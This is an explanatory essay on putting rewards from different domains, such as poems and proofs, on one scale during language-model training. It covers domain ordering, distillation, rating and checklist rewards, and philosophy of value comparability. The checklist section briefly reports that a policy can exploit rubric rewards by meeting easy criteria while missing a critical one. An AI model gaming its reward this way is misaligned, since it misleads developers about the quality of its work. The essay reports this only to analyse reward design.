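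A more direct test was to undo some of the changes. Resetting a selected 9.8% of the model to its state before question-answering training recovered 57.4% of the lost maths accuracy and lowered the question-answering score by 0.13 points. When only 1.3% was reset, a chosen set recovered 20.4% and a random set recovered nothing. The damage is therefore real but partly confined to a small share of the model, and reversing it there removes little of what the model learned later. The curvature explanation is less secure. At the end of the maths stage, the loss curved 4.5 to 7.4 times as steeply in the selected direction as in random ones, but by the end of the question-answering stage the curvature in that direction had turned negative.

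### Order and transfer between reasoning domains

Order can matter even more between domains that all have verifiers. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on maths, science, logic and other puzzles, using 5,000 problems from each. Training on science and then maths gave scores of 25.4% on science and 77.8% on maths. The opposite order gave 40.8% on science and 83.3% on maths. Models trained on only one of the two subjects scored 38.3% on science and 82.8% on maths.

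Nobody needs an exchange rate to choose between those two orders, because one is better for both domains. The choice is harder with three:

| Training | Maths | Science | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each domain alone | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 |
| Logic, then maths, then science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| Science, then maths, then logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 |
| All three mixed | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 |

The second sequence is worse than the first in every column. The mixture scores 3.6 points lower than the first sequence in maths, but 3.3 points higher in science and 8.1 higher in logic. Yang and colleagues rank the mixture first by averaging the three accuracies, which is reasonable but is still a choice to weight the domains equally.

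This result seems to conflict with the creative-writing experiment, where training on the domains in sequence, with a refresh, gave a better average score than training on them jointly. But maths finished about two points below its single-domain score in both mixed runs. The studies differ mainly in whether the sequence included a refresh and in how much the other domains gained from mixing.

Transfer is also lopsided. In *When Domains Interact*, training on any of the four domains raised maths accuracy by 18 to 26 points, but training on maths raised logic accuracy by only 9 points, compared with 77 for training on logic. The researchers suspect that the model had already seen a lot of maths in earlier training, so almost any further training brought out ability it already had.

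Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, used this unevenness to schedule training. Their method keeps a running average of each domain's gradient direction and computes its average cosine with those of the other domains. It samples a domain more often if its updates point the same way as the others' and the model is currently learning from it. On six domains with verifiers, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 33.9%, compared with 31.8% for random sampling and 32.1% for a schedule based only on how much the model was learning. A small Llama model also gained 2.1 points over random sampling. Each average covers three runs, so these results are more reliable than most of the others here.

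The schedule trained less on maths, which was among the least helpful domains for the others, but maths scores still rose slightly. Because the method scales every gradient to the same length, multiplying all of a domain's rewards by 20 would not change its transfer score. This makes the score useful for measuring conflict between domains whose rewards are in different units. It has a drawback as a rule for allocating training, because it rates a domain by how much it helps the others. Poetry might help no other domain and still be worth training, but the experiment had no writing domain to test this on.

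In *Reasoning Curriculum*, Pang, Kong and colleagues (2025) recommend starting with maths. They train a model on worked maths solutions, then use reinforcement learning on maths alone, and then on six domains together. The maths-only stage lowered scores on code and on predicting what a program does, but the joint stage more than made up for this. Qwen3-4B finished with an average of 61.3%, compared with 57.7% without the maths-only stage. However, the full recipe includes an extra stage of training, which may account for much of the benefit. When Yang, Liu and colleagues gave a maths-first schedule the same training budget as random sampling, it gained only 0.2 points on one model and 0.5 on the other.

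### Training one domain at a time

Training on one domain at a time appeals to developers partly because it keeps unlike rewards out of the same update. If every reward in a stage comes from one scorer, no one has to decide how many points on a poem equal a correct proof. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) write in *Nemotron-Cascade*, an NVIDIA report, that separate stages are also easier to engineer, because domains differ greatly in how long responses are and how long they take to check. They found that later stages "rarely degrade" results from earlier ones and sometimes improve them.

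Its successor, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), describes a training sequence with more precautions. The model trains first on instruction following, then on several domains together, including science questions and the use of software tools. A distillation stage follows, intended to limit the loss of earlier skills. The model then trains on human preferences, long documents, competitive programming and software engineering. In the first report, training on human preferences came before the domain stages, so even one company's developers have not settled on a fixed order.

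The developer faces the trade-off again when deciding what order to use, how long each stage should last and when to go back for a repair, and also when judging the result. In the creative-writing experiment, the sequence with a maths refresh scored higher than joint training by 1.24 points on maths, 2.44 on code and 0.38 on questions, but 1.01 lower on writing. Its plain average is higher, but joint training wins if a point on the writing test is worth more than about four times as much as a point on each of the others. A point of writing there is a judge's rating and a point of maths is one percent of problems solved, so there is no particular reason to count them equally.

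### Distilling specialists into one model

Many developers now train a separate specialist for each domain, then train a single model to imitate all of them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) both describe this method, the latter with twelve specialists. A poetry specialist can train on poem rewards with any offset and unit because its updates don't include proofs.

The usual second step is *multi-teacher on-policy distillation*. The new model, the student, writes a response to a prompt. The specialist for that prompt's domain, the teacher, then computes how probable it would have made each token. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the phone maker Xiaomi, gives the advantage of the token $y_t$ as

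$$A_t = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t)} + \alpha\,A_{\text{outcome}}.$$

The first term is positive when the teacher assigns the token a higher probability than the student does. The second is an ordinary advantage from a scorer, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. The Solar report leaves the scorer out and trains only to reduce the KL divergence between student and teacher.

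Poems and proofs are now both measured in nats of divergence between student and teacher, instead of in reward points. If the student could copy every teacher perfectly, all the divergences would be zero and their relative weight wouldn't matter. That is at least plausible, because the prompt tells the student which teacher to copy. In the MiMo report, the student matches or beats the best teacher in most domains but falls short in others. The developer then has to decide which shortfalls matter most.

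The distance between a student and its teacher, measured in nats, is a poor guide to how much quality the student has lost. A student that replaces words in a poem with equally good ones may be far from its teacher without writing worse poems, but one that is only slightly more likely to drop a minus sign may get many of its proofs wrong.

The scale of the original rewards can also affect the student through its teachers. In the earlier calculation, the best policies for poems and proofs were 0.125 and 2 nats from the reference model, and they differed only because the proof scores were more spread out. If those policies are the teachers and the student starts as the reference model, it has 16 times as much divergence to remove on a proof as on a poem. The MiMo formula averages over the tokens of each response. For a 100-token poem and a 4,000-token proof, the averages are 0.00125 and 0.0005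 nats per token, so the poem counts 2.5 times as much as the proof. Neither ratio reflects how much better the teachers write than the reference model.

Researchers have begun to adjust these weights deliberately. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) describes methods that balance the number of tokens from each domain, change the mix of domains during training or rescale each domain's feedback. Developers use much the same remedies for rewards. *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision* (2026) proposes letting teachers from other domains assess the same response, and using their assessments to restrict updates that might damage those teachers' domains. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists what the developer must still decide: which teacher is relevant, how much weight it gets and what to do when domains conflict, all of which come up when a user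 asks for a proof in verse.

Even a simple sampling rule determines how much of the training each domain gets. *P²-MOPD* (2026) uses 32 prompts from each of four domains in every batch, although its pool of law prompts is 3.7 times as large as its pool of finance prompts. An individual finance prompt therefore comes up 3.7 times as often as an individual law prompt. Sampling from the combined pool would treat the prompts equally, but law would get 3.7 times as much of the training as finance.

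## Can a common scale be built?

If judges only compare responses to the same prompt, their judgments leave the offset between poem scores and proof scores undetermined, so a common scale needs another link between the two domains. One approach is to have people judge work from both domains on the same terms. Another is to use something the domains share, such as a price, a checklist score or a set of models that attempted both. Each method gives poems and proofs numbers we can compare, but what a poem and a proof with the same number have in common depends on the method.

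### Comparing answers to different prompts

The most direct link is a large set of comparisons like the bridge in the earlier example. Sun and colleagues recommend such comparisons mainly because they think judges will make fewer mistakes, a reason unrelated to a common scale.

Sun and colleagues assume that a judge's chance of picking the better response depends only on the true gap in reward, and rises with it. Two responses from the same model to the same prompt are often about equally good, so they are hard to tell apart. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more. Sun and colleagues prove that comparisons across prompts are, on average, at least as accurate as comparisons within one. The proof requires that each prompt's rewards follow a symmetric, single-peaked curve of the same basic shape, and that accuracy rises ever more slowly as the gap grows. For example, if the gaps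 follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 point, a judge who follows the Bradley-Terry formula picks the better response 67% of the time. With a standard deviation of 2 points, that rises to 78%.

Their experiments support the argument. They trained small reward models on 40,000 comparisons and used each one to pick the best of 500 responses to new prompts. The models trained on comparisons across prompts picked better responses than those trained on same-prompt pairs. The advantage was largest when the same-prompt pairs were close in quality, such as the two middle-ranked responses out of ten. When the pairs were the best and worst of the ten, comparing across prompts helped less but did no evident harm.

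Neither result shows that the learned offsets are right. The "judge" in these experiments was an existing reward model with random errors added. That model gives every response a single number, so a common scale existed from the start. Picking the best of 500 responses to one prompt also does not use the offset.

The assumption about accuracy is less reliable for comparing a poem with a proof than for comparing two chat replies. If a judge sees a two-point gap between a poem and a proof only as clearly as a one-point gap between two poems, accuracy falls back to 67% and the advantage disappears. Even accurate judges would be measuring how well each response does what its prompt asked, and a mathematician and a poet may have different standards for that.

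### Rating every response on one scale

Developers can also ask people to rate each response by itself, for example from 0 to 4 for helpfulness. Ratings can fix an offset that comparisons leave open. Suppose two responses have ratings of 4 and 2, and a reward model gives them 14 and 12. The gap is right, but both scores are 10 points too high. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the average squared error for a prompt into two parts. If $e_j$ is the score of response $j$ minus its rating, and $\bar e$ is the average error for the prompt, then

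$$\text{average of } e_j^2 \;=\; \text{average of } (e_j - \bar e)^2 \;+\; \bar e^{\,2}.$$

The first part is the error in the gaps, which is 0 here, and the second is the error in the level, which is 100. Training on ratings penalizes both.

To test whether the second part is useful, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on HelpSteer, a dataset with four rated responses to each prompt. One version learned the correct average rating for each prompt. A second learned only the gaps between ratings. The researchers shuffled the averages among prompts for a third version, so it learned the wrong averages. They then pooled the responses to 1,123 new prompts, kept the 30% with the highest scores, and calculated the average human rating of those responses.

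| Model size | Gain in average rating over learning gaps only | Gain over shuffled averages | Same-prompt accuracy with correct averages | Same-prompt accuracy with gaps only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 0.095 | 0.122 | 73.4% | 74.2% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 0.118 | 0.111 | 75.3% | 76.1% |

Models with correct averages made better selections in all five training runs at both sizes, even though they were slightly worse at ranking responses to the same prompt. A developer who picked a reward model by its same-prompt accuracy, as the standard tests encourage, would therefore have picked the worse filter. The gains are modest but not trivial, since only 0.90 points were available on a separate set of HelpSteer prompts, where random selection gave an average rating of 2.83 and perfect selection gave 3.73.

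Ratings create a common scale only if raters use the numbers in the same way for every task. In HelpSteer, differences between prompts account for about 26% of the variation in ratings. In its successor, HelpSteer2, they account for almost none. The HelpSteer2 responses may have been about equally good from prompt to prompt, or the raters may have graded on a curve, giving a 3 to whatever was good for that prompt. The two datasets differ in their responses, raters and rating procedures, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski could not separate these explanations. If raters do grade on a curve, a poem and a proof that both get a 3 compare equally well with other responses to their own prompts, but may be far apart in quality.

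### The offsets that reward models already have

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested six released reward models, three of them trained on pairwise preferences. For each prompt, they generated twelve extra responses, averaged their scores, and subtracted that average from the score of every response they wanted to rank. This removed most of the offset without changing the order within each prompt. If the offsets were meaningless, the selection should have improved or stayed about the same.

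Subtracting the averages made the selected responses worse for all six models. The top 30% of responses by original score had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, and the subtraction lowered these by 0.07 to 0.33 points. In the worst case, it replaced half of the selected responses. The dropped responses had an average rating of 3.31 and their replacements 2.65, which accounts for the whole loss. Two Claude models used as judges also selected less helpful responses after the subtraction. On a test of instruction following, the share of selected responses that followed every instruction fell by 6 to 11 percentage points.

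So the offsets carry some information about quality, even in models whose preference data did not determine them. They are still far from correct. A better division of places between prompts could have raised the average rating by another 0.36 to 0.48 points, even with each model's order within prompts unchanged. Perfecting the order within prompts as well would have added at most 0.055 points. For this kind of filtering, nearly all of the remaining error is in how the models compare prompts.

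A fixed cut-off did not transfer well either. A cut-off that kept 30% of the responses to one half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 26% to 35% in the other half. On HelpSteer2, the same cut-off kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models, up to twice the intended share. Some of that increase may be justified, because HelpSteer2's responses come from different sources and more of them may deserve to pass.

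None of these tests compares poems with proofs. The closest evidence is that, on HelpSteer2, nearly all the released reward models gave lower scores to responses to longer prompts, by up to 0.39 standard deviations, while human ratings showed no clear difference. This bias could put proofs at a disadvantage, because a request for a proof may include a page of definitions, while a request for a poem can be one line long. Dividing the prompts by topic instead moved the average score by less than 0.15 standard deviations, but the topic groups were broad and did not isolate poetry or maths.

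There is also no evidence yet that a better filter produces a better model. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained one policy on data selected with the original scores and another on data selected after the subtraction. Ratings from two judge models showed no difference between the two policies.

### Satisfied users

Chatbot users often reveal what they think of a response in their next message. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) turned such messages into a scale in *WildReward*. They took conversations from WildChat, a large public collection, and had a language model sort the follow-up messages into categories. A flat rejection scores 1, a correction 2, an engaged follow-up question 3 and explicit satisfaction 4. They discarded neutral messages and trained a reward model on the remaining 186,000 examples.

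The reward model estimates the probability that the user's reaction will be above each level, and adds these up:

$$R = 1 + P(\text{above } 1) + P(\text{above } 2) + P(\text{above } 3).$$

If the probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. This formula gives one point for each step, so it assumes that the levels are equally spaced, which the training method does not.

Peng and colleagues wanted developers to be able to compare WildReward's scores across prompts. To test this, they collected 948 responses from other WildChat conversations and measured how often a response that pleased its user scored higher than one that displeased a different user. WildReward did this better than reward models trained on preference pairs, but it had some advantage because the same procedure produced its training labels and the test labels. On HelpSteer, which has human ratings, Modrzejewski and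 Radzikowski found that the top 30% of responses by WildReward's scores had an average rating of 3.24, no better than with the six ordinary reward models.

A user may also be satisfied with a bad response. Someone who asks for a proof and doesn't notice a false step will be as pleased as someone who gets a correct proof. Users also sometimes complain when a model rightly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues found and corrected 572 such cases. Their smaller reward model scored the proper refusal higher in 28.5% of test pairs without the corrections and in 90.4% with them.

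Users may also react differently to the same degree of failure in different domains. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% were neutral, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. A programmer whose code crashes has a reason to come back with the error message, but a reader who finds a poem dull may just ask for something else. That request is neutral and never enters the data, so the poems would look better than they are.

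### Checklists

Checklist rewards can link different tasks indirectly. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a checklist, or *rubric*, of 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt and labels each criterion by importance. An essential criterion has a weight of 1, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. The reward is the total weight of the criteria the response meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria on the list.

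Gunjal and colleagues write that this division makes rewards "comparable across prompts that differ in rubric count or weights". It does give every prompt's reward the same range, from 0 to 1. They also point out that a verifier is a rubric with one criterion, so a correct proof and a poem that meets its whole checklist both get 1.

But the score still depends on which criteria someone chose to list. Suppose a poem's checklist has two essential criteria, one important one and two optional ones, for a total weight of 3.3. A poem that misses one of the essentials scores 2.3/3.3, or 0.70. If we add three optional criteria that any competent poem meets, the same poem scores 3.2/4.2, or 0.76. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes how a policy can exploit this by meeting easy criteria to make up for missing a critical one.

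Even the scale's zero point depends on a convention. Suppose a checklist has one merit (the poem rhymes) and one fault (it contains a cliché), each with a weight of 1. A poem that neither rhymes nor contains a cliché scores 0 under the formula in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which subtracts points for faults and divides by the weight of the merits alone. The same poem scores 0.5 under the formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which gives credit for avoiding a fault.

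Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence either. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) considers judges that give each criterion a continuous score instead of a pass or a fail. Such a judge might raise its score from 0.2 to 0.9 when a poem meets one criterion, but only from 0.5 to 0.6 when it meets another. Both scores rise, as they should, but the first criterion then counts seven times as much as the second.

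Rubrics can still make good training rewards. On HealthBench, a medical test, Gunjal and colleagues' best version scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a version in which the judge had no rubric. The best version showed the judge the checklist and asked for a single rating from 1 to 10, instead of using the weighted sum. Because they trained with GRPO, which rescales the rewards for each prompt separately, their experiments don't test whether a 0.7 on one prompt is worth the same as a 0.7 on another.

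### Beating a reference

Another way to score poems like proofs is to count each one as a win or a loss. *Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives creative writing the same form of reward as maths, where a correct answer gets 1 and a wrong one gets −1. A judge model compares each piece of writing with a reference and gives it 1 if it is better and −1 if it is not.

The algorithm picks the reference at random from the other responses the policy has just written to the same prompt. A poem therefore gets the same reward for beating one of the policy's own drafts as a proof gets for being correct. About half of the drafts will win whether the policy writes well or badly, so the reward doesn't measure how good its poems are in general.

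Jia and colleagues considered using good responses from earlier in training as references, but the policy soon surpassed them. This creates a dilemma for anyone who wants a common scale. If the reference improves with the policy, the training signal stays useful, but the meaning of a win keeps changing. A fixed reference keeps that meaning constant until nearly every response wins. Even with fixed references, a win over a weak one means less than a win over a strong one.

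The method worked well for training. The model's score on the company's own writing test rose from 1.23 to 3.84. A model trained on an ordinary reward model scored 2.83, and its responses sometimes degenerated into gibberish. But in one creative-writing test, the judge that compared the drafts agreed with human preferences on only 57.5% of pairs, while the ordinary reward model agreed on 64.7%. A reward can therefore be good for training without being an especially accurate measure of quality, let alone one that applies to proofs.

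### Percentiles

A percentile compares a response with many references at once. Balashankar and colleagues prove that their conversion to percentiles, described earlier, keeps the order of the responses to each prompt. But it removes the size of the gaps between the original scores, along with the offset and the unit.

To see what that can hide, suppose we had a true scale of quality from 0 to 100. The reference model's poems about snow are all decent and nearly alike, with scores spread evenly from 70 to 72, while its proofs range evenly from 20 to 90. Training then moves the typical response from the 50th percentile to the 90th in both domains.

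| | Poems | Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Quality at the 50th percentile | 71.0 | 55.0 |
| Quality at the 90th percentile | 71.8 | 83.0 |
| Gain in percentile reward | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Gain in quality | 0.8 | 28.0 |

The two gains look identical, but the gain on proofs is 35 times as large. The levels are also misleading, because the worst poem, with a quality of 70, gets a reward of 0, while a proof with a quality of 69.7 gets 0.71.

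When a verifier only passes or fails proofs, a wrong proof of a hard problem can get nearly the same percentile as a correct proof of an easy one. Ties count as half, so if the reference model solves a problem with probability $p$, a correct proof gets $1 - p/2$ and a wrong one gets $(1-p)/2$. The difference is always 0.5 within a problem, but it can be much smaller between problems. A correct proof gets 0.55 on a problem that the reference model solves 90% of the time, and a wrong proof gets 0.45 on a problem it solves 10% of the time. Equal percentiles mean that two responses are equally unusual for the reference model, and its proofs of hard problems are usually wrong.

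The percentiles also have to be estimated from a sample. Balashankar and colleagues used 100 responses per prompt. Their general bound gives a 95% chance that every estimated percentile for a prompt is within about 0.14 of its true value, and most will be closer.

### Hours and prices

People get paid for both poems and proofs, so in a sense economies already exchange one for the other. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used pay to value 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. It multiplied the average estimate of how long an expert would need for each task by the occupation's median hourly wage.

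The dollar figure is set for each task, so it is the same for a brilliant response and a useless one. Patwardhan and colleagues measured quality separately by having experts in each occupation compare a model's work with a human professional's, without telling them which was which. Two experts agreed about 71% of the time.

A developer could combine the two measures by multiplying the chance of beating the professional by the value of the task. If a poem takes 3 hours at $30 an hour and a proof takes 12 hours at $60, the poem is worth $90 and the proof $720. One percentage point on proofs would then count as much as eight on poems. At least someone can state and defend this exchange rate, unlike most that normalization produces.

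An exchange rate based on hours and wages compares only what a poem and a proof cost to produce. A poem that took an afternoon may matter to thousands more people than a proof that took a month. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) treats hours multiplied by wages as the dollar value of the output. It has one set of times for experts working alone and another for experts using AI, and it mainly relies on the first so that the value doesn't depend on which AI model helped. That choice is sensible, but the need for it shows how loosely this measure follows quality. If AI halves the time an expert needs, the value calculated from the second set of times also halves, even if the work is just as good.

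Market prices avoid some of this. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, uses the amounts that clients paid. Prices reflect demand as well as cost, but they also depend on how much money the buyer has. A grieving daughter with little money may pay less for a poem than a company pays for a lemma, even if she needs it more.

### Tests with the same test-takers

If many models take both a poetry test and a maths test, their results show which scores tend to go together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used this idea to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. They gave each model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, and assumed that

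$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry formula. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

The zero and the unit are arbitrary here as well. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty changes none of the predicted scores, and neither does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues set both by giving one easy benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Because the benchmarks have models in common, these two choices set the scale for the whole collection.

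Suppose a maths test has a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, and a poetry test has a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 1. A model with a capability of 1.5 would score 27% on maths and 62% on poetry. At 2.5 it would score 73% and 82%. So this method can convert gains as well as levels. Here, a gain of 46 points on the maths test corresponds to a gain of 20 points on the poetry test.

The conversion assumes that one number describes everything a model can do, and Ho and colleagues say this is false. In their results, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while some Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. If a developer trained a model only on poetry, only its poetry score would improve, and the conversion would no longer hold where the developer wanted to use it. The difficulty assigned to each test also depends on what developers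 have worked on. If every company trained hard on maths for a year, the maths test would be rated easier relative to the poetry test, although neither test had changed.

Despite those limits, the scale's estimates of models' capabilities accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of their *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long a person would need to do them. So for these models, a task's difficulty on the scale roughly matches the time an expert would need. But the time horizons come mostly from software tasks, and difficulty and time may not match for poems.

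### Physics and drama

School examiners have faced this problem for far longer than AI developers. Suppose students who take both physics and drama average a C in physics and a B in drama. Physics may be a grade harder, or the students may have had a worse physics teacher or cared more about drama. Students who take both subjects may also differ from those who take only one.

In 2008, Robert Coe, an education researcher, applied a model much like Ho and colleagues' to the exam results of English 16-year-olds. He found that the same grade was considerably harder to get in some subjects than in others. He also argued that grades in different subjects can be compared only in terms of something that links them, such as general academic ability, and that anyone comparing them should say what that is. A physics grade and a drama grade could then indicate the same general ability without indicating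 equal achievement in physics and drama.

Statistical comparisons based on hundreds of thousands of candidates who took more than one subject had suggested that A-levels in sciences and modern languages were harder than others. In 2018 Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, still decided against grading those subjects more generously. Statistics could inform the decision, but whether to equalize difficulty was a question of policy.

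Coe's advice applies to rewards too. A developer who puts poems and proofs on one scale should be able to name what links them.

| Link | What equal scores equate | What would make it a measure of quality |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons across prompts | Judged success at the task | Evidence that judges hold both domains to the same standard |
| Ratings on one scale | A rater's mark | Evidence that raters don't mark each task on its own curve |
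| Users' reactions | Satisfaction | Users who can recognize a bad response, and who complain equally often in both domains |
| Share of a checklist | Completeness | Lists that cover what matters, with weights that mean the same on every list |
| Win against a reference | Rank against one response | References of equal quality |
| Percentile | Rank among one model's responses | The general standard of those responses and how widely they vary |
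| Hours or price | Cost, or what a buyer will pay | A reason to think that benefit follows cost or price |
| Shared test-takers | Difficulty for existing models | A reason to think that harder work is better work |

These links can give different results for the same pair. A limerick that delights the person who asked for it might tie on satisfaction with a routine lemma that takes a specialist all day, while the lemma has a much higher price. To average the two results, the developer would still have to decide how many dollars equal one point of satisfaction.

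## Is there a fact about which is better?

When two scales rank a limerick and a lemma differently, anyone who asks which scale is right assumes that the limerick is better, that the lemma is better, or that they are exactly equal. Philosophers have argued about that assumption for decades, mostly using careers, desserts and artists as examples.

### Better in what respect?

Ruth Chang argues in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that a comparison of value is incomplete until we name the respect of comparison, which she calls the *covering consideration* or *covering value*. For example, saying that Mozart is better than Michelangelo leaves open whether we mean in creativity, chess or spelling.

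Suppose poem A is newly written, and proof C is a sound write-up of Euclid's argument that there are infinitely many primes. A woman asked for the poem to read at her father's funeral. A student asked for the proof but could have found it in a textbook.

| Covering value | Likely verdict | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Creativity | A, because C repeats an argument more than 2,000 years old | A new proof, and a poem made of stock phrases |
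| Usefulness to the person who asked | A, because the student has other sources | A student with an exam in an hour, and a mourner who has already found a poem |
| Success as an instance of its kind | C, because it is a complete and correct proof, while A is only a decent poem | A gap in the proof |

In the earlier bridging example, judges decided which response was better for its own prompt. If the question had been which was more creative, they might have split differently, which would have changed the offset between the two domains.

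Asking which is better "overall" still requires a covering value. Chang allows that this value may be just a list of everything that counts, such as the salary, interest and free time that make a career good. But we can't learn from a list how to weigh its items.

Some philosophers think that values have a fixed order of importance, with human life far above a good meal. Chang replies with the example of an emergency doctor who could save lives for 20 hours a day but works 16 and spends some of the remaining time on fine meals. A balance of values also matters in that choice, so the doctor has not misjudged the value of life. By the same reasoning, we could not rank a proof above a poem just by saying that truth matters more than beauty.

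### The small-improvement argument

Naming the respect may not be enough. Take a fine poem P and a fine proof Q, and compare them as instances of their kinds. Let P+ be the same poem with one weak adjective replaced by a better one. The *small-improvement argument* then runs as follows:

1. P is neither better nor worse than Q.
2. P+ is better than P.
3. P+ is not better than Q.
4. If P and Q were equally good, anything better than P would also be better than Q. P+ would then be better than Q, which contradicts step 3. So P and Q are not equally good.
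5. Therefore P is not better than Q, not worse, and not equally good.

Weights don't behave like this. If two bags balance exactly, a coin added to one of them tips the scale.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, R. Duncan Luce published a version of this argument about preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. Joseph Raz later applied it to a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Derek Parfit imagined two poets and a novelist competing for a literary prize. The judges might think that neither the novelist nor the first poet is better than the other, and that the second poet is slightly better than the first. They would not have to conclude that the second poet is better than the novelist.

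Steps 1 and 3 rest on our judgement of a difficult pair, which may be mistaken. Chang therefore offers a version of the argument that doesn't depend on judging any particular pair. Some legal careers pay so well that they are better than a given career in philosophy, and others pay so badly that they are worse. If we raise the salary of a worse legal career a dollar at a time, and a single dollar can't turn it from worse to better, then at some salary in between it is neither. The two careers can't be equally good at that salary either, because then fifty cents more would make the legal career better and fifty cents less would make it worse, so a single dollar would turn it from worse to better after all.

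### Four explanations

Philosophers disagree about why such cases arise.

| Explanation | What is true of P and Q |
|---|---|
| Ignorance | One is better or they are equally good, but we don't know which |
| Vagueness (John Broome) | It is neither true nor false that P is better |
| Incomparability (Raz) | Neither is better, they are not equally good, and no other positive relation of value holds between them |
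| Parity (Chang) | Neither is better and they are not equally good, but they are comparable in a fourth way, which Chang calls being *on a par* |

The case for ignorance is that our judgement may be too coarse to detect small differences. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, responds with a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie, where all that matters is which tastes better to you now. You taste both and judge that neither is better. Adding whipped cream improves the pie, but you still don't judge it better than the sorbet. You are the authority on how things taste to you, so it is hard to see what fact you could be missing.

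That argument is convincing for desserts, but nobody can judge the quality of a proof with the same authority. In her 2002 paper, Chang considers an appointments committee that reads everything two philosophers have written and concludes that neither has shown more talent. She argues that anyone who blames this conclusion on ignorance must explain why careful people make the mistake so regularly. The challenge is fair but not decisive, because careful people using a coarse scale would also make regular mistakes.

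Some philosophers also object that, as a matter of the logic of comparative words like "better", for any two things, one is at least as good as the other. If they are right, the conclusion of the small-improvement argument is false for every poem and proof, so one of its premises must be wrong.

Broome's explanation is that "better" is vague, like "bald". Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't settle the matter. If "better" has borderline cases, steps 1 and 3 may be indeterminate instead of true. Defenders of this view add that it assumes little, since everyone already accepts that words are vague. Broome also argues that vagueness and incommensurability can't coexist, but according to the encyclopedia, there are many counterexamples to the principle he relies on.

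Chang replies that we can settle a borderline case by tossing a coin. Suppose Jack and Jill must each sort a man with a little hair into a "bald" or a "not bald" pile, with nothing at stake. If they choose different piles, they have no real disagreement. But if they differ over whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo, each can give arguments, and tossing a coin would be an inappropriate way to settle the question. Chang concedes that there might be a kind of vagueness that leaves room for argument, but says its defenders would have to explain how it works.

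### Superb poems and botched proofs

Raz and Chang agree that neither P nor Q is better and that they are not equally good, but disagree about whether they can be compared at all. Chang argues that they can, starting with pairs in which one item is a *notable* example of its kind and the other only a *nominal* one. A superb poem is surely a greater success than a proof that divides by zero. In her own example, Mozart is more creative than Talentlessi, an invented and very bad sculptor.

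These cases show that some things of different kinds can be compared. P and Q may still be incomparable, because someone can accept every lopsided verdict and still hold that close pairs have no ranking. Lopsided pairs are also of limited use for linking reward scales, because they leave the offset imprecise.

Chang uses the *chaining argument* to try to show that the close pairs are comparable, as the lopsided ones are. She imagines a line of sculptors from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo, each differing slightly from the last in a single respect. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi. If one small difference can't make a comparable pair incomparable, then Mozart is also comparable with the next sculptor, and so on up to Michelangelo. But by the small-improvement argument, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and they are not equally creative. So they must stand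 in a fourth relation.

The principle about small differences has exceptions, and Chang gives one. Suppose we can't weigh one person's well-being against another's, so we call a situation better only if someone gains and nobody loses. A situation in which you have 10 units of well-being and I have 9 is then incomparable with one in which you have 9 and I have 10. But if your 9 rises to 10, the second situation becomes better than the first, so a small change has made an incomparable pair comparable.

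Chang therefore limits the principle to cases where we can balance one respect against another. This is a serious limitation for poems and proofs, because whether we can balance imagery against rigour is part of the dispute. *Parity and Comparability* raises the related worry that assuming the principle may beg the question against incomparability. Elson (2014) argues in *Heaps and Chains* that the chain exploits the vagueness of "comparable". It would then resemble the old puzzle that concludes a single grain must be a heap, because removing one grain never turns a heap into something else. The lopsided cases are much more secure than the chain Chang builds from them.

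### What a single score rules out

Two real numbers are either equal or one is larger. So if we read rewards as measures of quality, a model that gives every response a single number ranks any two responses as equally good or one as better. Decision theorists call this *completeness*, and it is one of the axioms behind scalar reward. It fails if two responses are on a par or incomparable.

Suppose we give P and Q a score of 4.00 each because neither is better. P+ is better than P, so it needs a higher score, such as 4.01. But then P+ also scores higher than Q, which contradicts step 3. Giving P and Q different scores contradicts step 1, so no three numbers fit all the judgements.

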